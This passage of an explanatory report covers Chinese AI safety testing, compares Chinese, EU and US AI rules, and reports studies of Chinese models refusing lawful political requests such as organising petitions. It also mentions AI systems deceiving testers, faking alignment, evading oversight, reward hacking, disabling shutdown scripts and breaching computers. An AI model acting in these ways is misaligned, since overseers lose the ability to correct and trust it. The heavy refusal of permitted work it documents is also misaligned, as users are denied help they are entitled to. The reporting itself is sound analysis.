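These results are poor, but they measure misuse, in which a model follows a malicious person's instructions. Loss of control would involve a model taking actions nobody requested, such as breaking into a computer, and a model could do that even if it refused every request for attack code. In February 2026, CAICT added the risks of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to its tests.

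CAICT anonymised most of its results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out, so a company choosing a coding model cannot tell from them which two to avoid. CAICT may need to offer anonymity to get the companies it tests to cooperate, since it works with an industry alliance to persuade them to take part.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also state-backed, researches how to make such tests more realistic. With two other institutions, it built a benchmark in which a model has to find its way through several computers, some harmless and some behind real defences. None of the seven models it tested in 2025 got past those defences, but that result stopped being reassuring within a year, given the break-ins that TC260 described in September 2026.

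The laboratory and Concordia AI also wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025), a voluntary guide for developers. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. This approach resembles the safety policies of American laboratories, in which a company decides in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards.

Concordia also publishes a State of AI Safety in China report, most recently in July 2026, and runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. In May 2026, Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. This rise does not mean a catastrophe has become several times more likely. The difference between the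 trends in misuse and loss of control is more informative. Developers know how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and customers and regulators can see whether it does. Developers know much less about how to make sure a model accepts correction.

### What developers do and disclose

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed an AI safety pledge that proposed a system for testing models. By autumn 2026, Concordia AI was reporting more specific measures. Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, and ByteDance had a new safety department. DeepSeek was working on "reward hacking" by agents, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its developers score it instead of doing the task properly. DeepSeek's work is the closest of these to the alignment problem, because a model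 that has learned to exploit its scoring has learned an aim its developers did not intend.

American companies publish the best-known evidence of their own systems' failures. Singer and colleagues cite reports by developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, of AI systems that deceived people to achieve a goal, pretended to share human values or got around human oversight. Such findings are embarrassing to publish but more useful to outsiders than a pledge. CAICT's scores would be more useful if it named the models. In 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one.

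American companies' fuller disclosure does not show that their models are safer, and the models in Anthropic's four incidents were American. A company that tests more will find more to report, so judging developers by how many failures they publish would penalize the most open ones.

Chinese developers publish their models' weights. They promote these models partly by saying that cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Outsiders can test the models' safety without the company's permission, and more thoroughly than they can test a closed American model. But anyone can also remove the safeguards. TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit them, and open ones because their developers cannot repair every copy. A staged release like Zhipu's at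 least gives a developer time to find a serious flaw before it publishes weights it cannot take back.

### Signs of growing concern

The main evidence that China's leaders take loss of control seriously is what they have said. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, collects their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time and called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Yi Zeng, who had represented China in the UNESCO talks, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. At the same meeting, China's ambassador said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

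MIRI chose these quotations because they were promising, so they are a poor guide to how much attention the subject gets in Beijing. Officials also have diplomatic reasons to sound responsible abroad. But some evidence suggests that Xi's speech mattered at home. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Two months later, TC260 put nearly the same list, in the same order, into the principles of its new framework. Chinese officials routinely repeat Xi's phrases, which can be an empty gesture, but they also use them to justify work they could not easily start on their own.

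In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a stronger warning in the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It described signs that frontier models were already escaping human constraints, and warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Carnegie's Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*. Officials and scholars can take the essay's publication in *Qiushi* as a sign that the subject is safe to discuss, although the essay is not policy.

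The Party also has a selfish reason to care about this risk because, as Sheehan and Singer note, an AI system beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control too. The government already worries about chatbot output on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, so it is likely to worry about AI agents that don't follow instructions.

### One word for safety and security

Sceptics reply that foreigners misread *anquan*, which means both safety and security, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). English translators must choose between the two, and their choice can make a document about protecting the state look like one about preventing accidents. For instance, Chinese officials often say that technology should be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* interpreted the phrase, which appeared in an essay on national security,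 as a hint of concern about loss of control. That may be right, but "controllable" can also mean that the state controls the technology.

Version 3.0 of the framework uses *anquan* broadly. The *anquan* risks it lists include models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. It also uses "alignment" in two ways. In one passage, the word refers to a model absorbing its safety rules. In another, bad training data disturbs the alignment of a model's values and may lead it to produce illegal content, which in China includes some political speech.

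Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, makes the sceptical case. He compared the companies' safety pledge with the filing standard, which puts violations of the core socialist values at the top of its list of risks. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had also contributed to the standard. A set of sample test questions, partly written by a key body in the drafting of the standard, treated the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. Colville concludes that when these companies promise "AI safety", they probably mean something that puts the Party's security first.

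CAICT's risk ranking supports the sceptics. In November 2025 it gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term. It ranked data leaks by chatbots higher. CAICT also observed that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones on compliance with China's laws, policies and values. But the ranking is now a year old, and CAICT's decision in February to test for frontier risks suggests its priorities have shifted.

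Colville's evidence shows that *anquan* includes the security of the Party, but the term could also cover the danger of uncontrolled AI. TC260, which wrote both the filing standard and the framework, can want a chatbot to avoid the subject of Taiwanese democracy and also want an agent to stop when told. The framework describes models that disable their shutdown scripts, which would make little sense as a coded reference to censorship.

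Officials regulate political content much more strictly than loss of control. For political content, a company must meet a pass mark, complete a filing and retrain its model after a violation, or risk suspension. Loss of control is covered only by a non-binding framework. One explanation is that officials care less about it. Another is that political answers are easier to test, since a model that conceals its aims may behave well only while it is being tested.

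Economic ambition also limits what officials will do. The framework makes promoting AI innovation the first priority, although it also requires prompt action against risks to human survival. When several American AI leaders proposed slowing frontier model development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, attributes this response to Beijing's belief that such proposals are an attempt to hold China back. That same month, Xi said in Washington that AI must remain under human control. He can consistently want both control and speed, and so can the US president, who called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Neither government has explained what it would do if its developers had to choose between the two.

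TC260's new working group could answer much of the sceptics' case by adding a fourth question bank to the filing standard. The bank would cover shutdown and deception, with a pass mark like the one for political questions.

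## How do China's ethics and rules differ from those of the United States and the European Union?

On paper, China, the United States and the European Union (EU) all want AI to be safe, fair and under human control. They differ mainly over who decides what those words mean and whether citizens can use the rules against the government. The EU protects citizens from the government most explicitly, although it has postponed a large part of that protection. In the United States, protection comes mostly from the constitution and state laws, and the federal government has been trying to override the states' AI laws. China protects consumers and children from companies fairly strictly but gives people little protection from the government.

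### Principles that look alike

Three of the best-known statements of AI ethics appeared in 2019. In April, an expert group working for the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In May, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles with American support. In June, a committee of China's science ministry issued eight principles for "responsible AI". The committee added the more detailed *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021.

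The four texts share much of their vocabulary, and all call for safety, fairness, privacy and responsibility for what AI systems do. The Chinese norms of 2021 are the most concrete on human control, since they say people should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or stop a system at any time. Yang finds that the norms also match international thinking on transparency, bias, misuse and risk prevention. In June 2019, China and the other G20 members endorsed a version of the OECD principles that asks developers to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

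Principles with the same name differ in meaning when someone wants to use them against a powerful institution. In the EU guidelines, fairness includes a person's ability to contest an AI system's decision and obtain redress, whereas in the Chinese norms it mainly means spreading the benefits of AI widely and giving people equal opportunities. The norms mention human rights, but the same sentence tells developers to follow national or regional ethics, and the next gives priority to the public interest. The EU guidelines are based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which judges can enforce against governments.

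Yang adds that foreigners cannot easily tell what Chinese regulators mean when they encourage content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting". Yang sees another obstacle in China's policy, which starts from protecting itself and beating its competitors and so makes those competitors uneasy. But Yang's account of the United States suggests that this obstacle is not unique to China. A 2016 White House report mentioned national security five times in 58 pages, mostly in the names of agencies or in lists. By 2019, a presidential order described leadership in AI as vital to the country's economic and national security.

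None of the four texts is binding, so the laws are a better guide to what each government will actually enforce.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. DeepSeek therefore has to follow it in Europe, as OpenAI does. The duties depend on how much harm a use could cause, and most uses carry few or none. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the law bans:

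- manipulating or deceiving people in harmful ways;
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability;
- social scoring;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone;
- scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- reading people's emotions at work or in schools;
- inferring traits such as race, religion or political opinions from biometric data;
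- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions;
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Several of these bans restrain governments at least as much as companies. On social scoring, the EU has made binding what UNESCO only recommends.

High-risk uses are legal but heavily regulated. These uses include marking exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and identifying people remotely. Developers of these systems must manage the risks, check their data quality, keep records and make human oversight possible. Some users, including public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

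In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. The timetable is now as follows:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules; the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | The ban on sexual images without consent; labelling by generative systems already on the market |
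| December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment and policing (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) states in its recitals that late technical standards and slow national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

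Critics attack the Omnibus from both sides. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, calls it deregulation presented as simplification and criticizes the Commission for relying heavily on discussions with industry. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and that the changes only gave Brussels more time. The missing standards are a real obstacle, because a company can hardly prove that it meets a requirement nobody has specified. But the Omnibus also weakened duties that did not depend on standards, and there EDRi's description is fairer than the official label of simplification. For example, companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support such training.

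The duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have kept to schedule. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do widespread harm to safety, fundamental rights or society. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to provoke failures, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. A voluntary code of practice, which nearly 1,000 participants helped to write, offers one way to comply. Its safety chapter covers the risk of humans losing control of a model, which China's filing standard leaves out. Developers must also consider risks that arise while building a model, although the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research before release.

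### Washington and the states

The United States has no general AI law. Federal policy comes mostly from presidential orders, which bind federal agencies but can't impose new duties on private companies the way an act of Congress can. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, aimed to keep the country ahead by cutting regulation and building data centres faster. It also called on NIST, the standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to AI risks.

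On the same day, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and developers not to deliberately build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the second principle by disclosing the instructions or specifications behind the model. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

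The order resembles the Chinese rules in one important respect, because a political leader tells developers which ideas to keep out. It names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts to avoid. A model that accurately summarised social scientists' research on these two concepts could satisfy the first principle but leave its developer worried about violating the second.

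However, the order's reach is much narrower than that of Article 4 of China's Interim Measures. It covers federal purchases, allows exceptions for national security systems and says that Washington should be "hesitant" to regulate models on the private market. A company that ignores it loses a large customer but can still sell to everyone else. The order's indirect effect may be wider. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump urging all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, and a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers than a separate one for the government. Chinese developers have the same incentive to use one model at home and abroad.

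Most American rules on AI come from the states, nearly 40 of which considered AI laws in 2025. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes federal attempts to stop state regulation. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating how companies develop models. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

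California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models that include binding rules on loss of control, while China has only non-binding guidance on it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include some cases in which a model causes injury after its developer loses control of it, or in which it deceives the developer to get around monitoring. New York's law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

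### Secret tests before release

In 2026 the federal government also became more interested in testing models before their release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of 2 June, directs security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are powerful enough to be covered. Their developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly authorises no licensing requirement. A draft from May had proposed 90 days, but Trump postponed signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

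*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that US officials finished designing the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Officials had not published the framework by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The public therefore does not know what an American model has to do to pass, whereas the 31 risks and the pass marks for Chinese chatbots are public.

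There is a reasonable case for keeping the thresholds secret. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that publishing them could reveal what American agencies know about attacking and defending computers. But the tests cover hacking, so secrecy also makes it hard to know whether anyone in the federal government is checking for other dangers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience evaluating advanced models, but it relies on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a release.

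### The three systems side by side

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the values | The Communist Party, through the regulators | Legislators, within the Charter of Fundamental Rights; experts and companies help write codes and standards | Mostly the companies; the president for federal purchases; some states |
| Approval before or after launch | Official review before a public chatbot launches | No licence for chatbots; checks before sale for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No approval; voluntary federal tests before release |
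| Limits on the state's own use of AI | Few | Bans on social scoring and most live face recognition, but not for national security | The constitution and some state and city laws |
| Independent courts | No; the Party leads the courts | Yes | Yes |
| Public disclosure | Lists of filed services, without their test results | Summaries of training data; a register of high-risk systems | Developers' safety plans under state law; federal tests unpublished |

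Of the three, the EU comes closest to turning its ethics principles into duties that also bind officials. But its standards bodies are undemocratic in some ways. The University of Turku reports criticism that they work opaquely and that large technology companies, which can afford to send experts, may dominate them. What "human oversight" means in practice, for example, may be defined in a technical standard that one of these bodies is still writing.

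### A companion chatbot for teenagers

Suppose a company wants to offer 15-year-olds a virtual partner. China has banned this for under-18s since July 2026.

The EU has no such age limit. Article 5 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) forbids a system to exploit a person's age in a way that distorts their behavior and is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would have to show this for each product, probably after teenagers had begun to use it. The EU also requires a chatbot to make clear that it is a machine.

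No federal law in the United States deals specifically with such products. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and people injured by a violation can sue. Yang notes that China's draft rules addressed worries raised by American lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots.

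The Chinese rule offers teenagers the clearest protection because it applies even if no one has been harmed yet. Its drawback is that adults have to go through identity checks.

### Police face recognition

The order reverses when the police use the AI. In the EU, police may run live face recognition on a city's cameras only to look for missing people and certain victims of crime, to prevent a terrorist attack or a threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes. They may not use it to find someone merely for attending a demonstration. Permitted searches also require a national law that allows them and advance approval from a judge or independent authority. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete everything. A match alone cannot justify a decision that has harmful legal consequences for someone.

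This protection has gaps. The ban covers only live recognition, so searching recorded footage the next day falls under the high-risk rules, which do not start until December 2027. The AI Act also exempts systems that governments use only for national security, and a government could be tempted to call a troublesome protest movement a security matter.

Some American cities prohibit police from using face recognition, while others allow it with few conditions. Courts have also provided some protection. In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by a man whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match, and agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone. The settlement helps protect people against careless use but does not stop police from scanning a crowd.

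Chinese law permits cameras in public places for public security, and the police do not need a judge's approval to search the images. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes extensive use of algorithmic systems to police and control ethnic minorities. China's rules against ethnic discrimination by chatbots do not restrain such systems, because those rules cover only companies that serve the public.

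### A chatbot asked to criticise the head of government

A user could also ask a chatbot for the strongest criticisms of the country's leader. A Chinese developer has good reason to make the model refuse or answer blandly, since officials could decide that the criticism harms the national image.

The AI Act contains no rule against political criticism, and the EU Charter protects freedom of expression. Even when the EU banned AI systems that undress people in photographs, legislators treated the ban as a limit on free expression that they had to justify, and they confined it to realistic depictions of identifiable people. But some member states punish insults to politicians, so a chatbot that moved from criticism to abuse could get its user into legal trouble in Germany.

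In the United States, the constitution stops the government from punishing a company because its chatbot criticised the president. Trump's order on "woke AI" would also allow such criticism when a user asks for it. Officials can still pressure companies. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from four of them, complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. A company would probably win such a case in court, but a lawsuit would cost it more than avoiding the subject.

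### Market, rights and state

The legal scholar Anu Bradford classifies the American approach to regulating technology as market-driven, the European one as rights-driven and the Chinese one as state-driven. This typology fits the police case well but the companion chatbot case less well, because "state-driven" China protects teenagers the most and a state in the "market-driven" US has passed its own law.

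According to a University of Turku summary, Wenlong Li argues that such labels hide disputes inside each system, the gap between written rules and their enforcement, and how regulation and industry shape each other. All three problems appear in this comparison. "The American approach" could mean the White House's or California's. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so people cannot yet use the rights those rules protect. Industry helped to shorten Washington's review period from 90 to 30 days, and Chinese companies help to write the standard they have to pass.

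The second part of the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds that China, the United States and the European Union share several regulatory tools. Each concentrates on riskier uses, requires some transparency and has adopted or proposed labels for AI-generated content. The paper also warns that all three could let practicality become an excuse for weakening protections. The shared tools make it easier for companies to sell in several markets, but they are a weaker guide to values, since governments can use the same tool for quite different ends.

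Bradford's typology is most useful for describing whose claims usually win when they conflict. It now describes the United States less reliably, because the federal government intervenes in AI companies' affairs much more than the word "market" suggests.

### Rights against the state

Yaqiu Wang mainly criticizes Chinese AI governance for leaving out the rights that people hold against their own government. China's 2025 action plan on global AI governance supports privacy and data security but does not address freedom of expression or access to information. Privacy rules can be valuable and still leave this gap, because a government can stop advertisers from collecting citizens' messages while its own police read them.

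Some of Wang's evidence is weaker. Wang counts it against China that it did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, but China was not eligible to sign because it is not a Council member and had not helped draft the convention. Wang also cites China's refusal to endorse declarations on the military use of AI, but acknowledges that the United States also refused to endorse the latest one, at a summit in Spain in early 2026. The domestic evidence is much stronger, because the Chinese government chose its own laws and the limits on its own police.

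Defenders of China can reply that the US government also presses companies over values, and not only through purchasing rules. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI, Collin Burns, after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic, according to the Asia Society. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations. The government also used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, on the grounds that adversaries might get around its safeguards. These actions might make a developer doubt that the government's voluntary tests are really optional.

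The most serious case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Such a designation can keep a company's products out of other contractors' work for the military, which goes further than declining to buy them.

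The Pentagon could argue that voters can replace a government that misuses AI in war but never chose Anthropic, and that a military that depends on a supplier's permission could lose a tool in an emergency. Yet the limits Anthropic asked for were close to what UNESCO's members, including China, had agreed on surveillance and life-and-death decisions. Anthropic, a private company, was defending something like the shared values in an international text against its own elected government. It defended them only partly, because its limit on mass surveillance would have protected only Americans.

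The dispute also shows how American and Chinese pressure differ. Anthropic publicly refused, kept selling Claude and sued the government. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A Chinese developer that rejected the core socialist values could not open its chatbot to the public, and any court it turned to would be under the same Party's leadership.

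But independent judges do not guarantee that a company will win. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the ruling still stood in mid-November while Anthropic sought a rehearing. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any developer that wants to keep limits on what governments do with its models has some ability of this kind, so the same reasoning could be used against other developers.

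## How much political control shows up in Chinese models?

Most Chinese models refuse or slant a large share of requests about Chinese politics but behave much like American models on other subjects. The share varies widely by developer, task and language. Some recent models refuse about nine in ten requests for help with lawful political activity in China, while another writes posts critical of the Chinese government almost as readily as posts about the Olympics.

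### Nine models and 145 questions

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, February 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, but completed fewer with Baidu's Ernie Bot.

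With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Some models answered but withheld the information. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the essential facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 percent, within OpenAI's range. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and replied that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". Another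 answer described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. That may be an ordinary mistake by a model trained on very little text about him, although censorship is one reason there is so little.

Pan and Xu then tested other explanations for the refusals. If gaps in censored Chinese training text were the only cause, the refusals should mostly disappear in English. The models did refuse less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. (Ernie Bot was not included in this test.) The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, about topics that people in China can look up on Baidu's censored search engine. This makes it less likely that the refusals occurred because the Chinese models were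 less capable or because their developers had different customers in mind.

Deliberate restriction is the most likely explanation for these results. But Pan and Xu caution that the results do not show that regulation caused the restriction, because Chinese and American developers differ in many ways besides the laws they face. ChatGLM refused least, and its developers released it before China's chatbot rules took effect in August 2023. This hints that regulation played a role, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness equally well.

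Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so BaiChuan's 60 percent is a poor guide to what users would see today. DeepSeek, from 2025, is the only recent Chinese model in the comparison. It even refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Officials probably did not want this, since China's filing standard treats refusals of harmless questions as a fault.

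### Changing only the country

A model could refuse many questions about Chinese politics simply because it avoids politics everywhere. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested for this in newer models by changing only the country in otherwise identical requests. Each request came from an "ordinary citizen" who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful, such as organising a petition or writing an opinion piece about a pension reform. One version named Chinese cities and the Chinese government, another named a foreign democracy, and a third used fictional towns. These are the refusal rates in English:

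| Model | Requests about China | Requests about a foreign country |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% |
| Four American models, average | 22.9% | 0% |

The Chinese models refused about as often for fictional towns as for foreign countries, so it was the mention of China that raised the refusal rate. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and referred the user to official channels.

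The test is limited because every foreign country in it was a democracy. A model that had learned not to endanger its users would also refuse requests about China more often, since organising a protest there can lead to prison. This caution may explain much of the American models' 22.9 percent refusal rate. It is a less convincing explanation for the Chinese models, which refused nearly four times as often. Researchers could better distinguish such caution from political control by adding countries such as Saudi Arabia or Vietnam.

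### Why models refuse to organise a pro-government march

Half of the requests asked for help organising other people, and half asked for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user supported or opposed the government's policy. When the user opposed the policy, the Chinese models refused 42 percent of the solitary tasks and 66 percent of the organising ones. When the user supported it, they still refused 24 percent and 54 percent. A user who wanted to lead a peaceful march in favour of the government was therefore more likely to be refused than one who wanted to criticise it in a newspaper.

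This is consistent with earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often left harsh criticism online and concentrated on posts that could bring people together. Criticism can be useful to the leadership because it shows where local officials are failing. A march shows people how many others are willing to turn out, and its organisers learn to assemble a crowd without the Party. They could later use the same contacts and skills against the government. China's chatbot rules reflect this concern by singling out services with "the capacity for social mobilization".

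Organising raised the models' refusal rate by 27 percentage points for political activity, but by only 8 points for apolitical events such as a charity book drive. But the theory does not fit every developer. Organising raised Doubao's refusal rate by 49 points, Qwen's by 42 and Kimi's by 19, while DeepSeek's fell by 2. DeepSeek refused nearly all requests about politics in China, whether or not they involved other people.

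The models are also less selective than the human censors in the earlier research, since they refused so much criticism that could not mobilise anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95 percent of the time. (Doubao often refused even to classify requests to organise in China.) Private companies' incentives may explain why the models are less selective. A developer risks punishment if its model gives a forbidden answer, but gains nothing if officials learn from the criticism the model helps people write.

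Refusal rates alone would have given a misleading picture of how the models behaved in Chinese. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from 62 points in English to 18 in Chinese. However, about 23 percent of the Chinese answers were evasive or heavily qualified, compared with 2 percent of the English ones. When these partial answers were counted as failures to help, the gap in Chinese grew to 32 points. It was still much smaller than in English, and the experiment does not explain why.

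A high rate of political refusals can mean that a model respects shared values, depending on what it refuses. Liu and colleagues also tested requests for help with authoritarian abuses such as rigging elections, staging a coup or persecuting an ethnic group. The Chinese models refused 89 percent of them and the American models 65 percent. The American average was low mainly because Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 21 percent, and with so few models the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

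### Posts critical of China

Another test measures what models will write for a user. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would help spread claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. In July 2026 they ran a control experiment with 50 uncontroversial political facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They asked 19 models to turn each claim into a social media post, using four wordings, and measured how often the post kept the claim at full strength.

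| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

Ten of the 19 models' scores fell by less than 10 points or not at all. OpenAI's models fell by 12 to 18 points, but not necessarily because of censorship. A model could lose marks for adding legal context that softened a claim such as "Taiwan is a de facto independent nation". Such softening is unlikely to explain DeepSeek V4 Flash's fall of 78 points.

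GLM 5.2, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), is the exception among the Chinese models. Zhipu also developed ChatGLM, which refused least in Pan and Xu's test. Zhipu has to follow the same laws as DeepSeek and Moonshot, so its model shows that Chinese law does not force developers to build these refusals into every version they offer. Zhipu may rely more on filters in its Chinese service, although the test covered only English posts and GLM might behave differently in Chinese.

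GLM was willing to criticise China, but it also wrote 76 percent of the posts based on state propaganda, compared with 25 percent for Kimi K3 and 45 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi looks better than OpenAI's model here, but Quelle and colleagues warn that political censorship may explain part of its low score. A filter that blocks any mention of Xinjiang, for example, would stop both true and false claims about it.

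### Slanted answers

A model can also answer fluently but leave out what the government would dislike. In one example from *DeepSeek for healthcare*, a user asked DeepSeek about past failings in Chinese public health, and the model replied that it was important to "focus on the positive achievements". A test that counts refusals would miss such an answer.

Slant is hard to score because the researcher must decide what an unslanted answer would look like. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in English and in the traditional Chinese characters used there. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, and two other Chinese models also did slightly worse in English. Ko suggests that the developers deliberately optimised these models to spread Beijing's account to foreigners.

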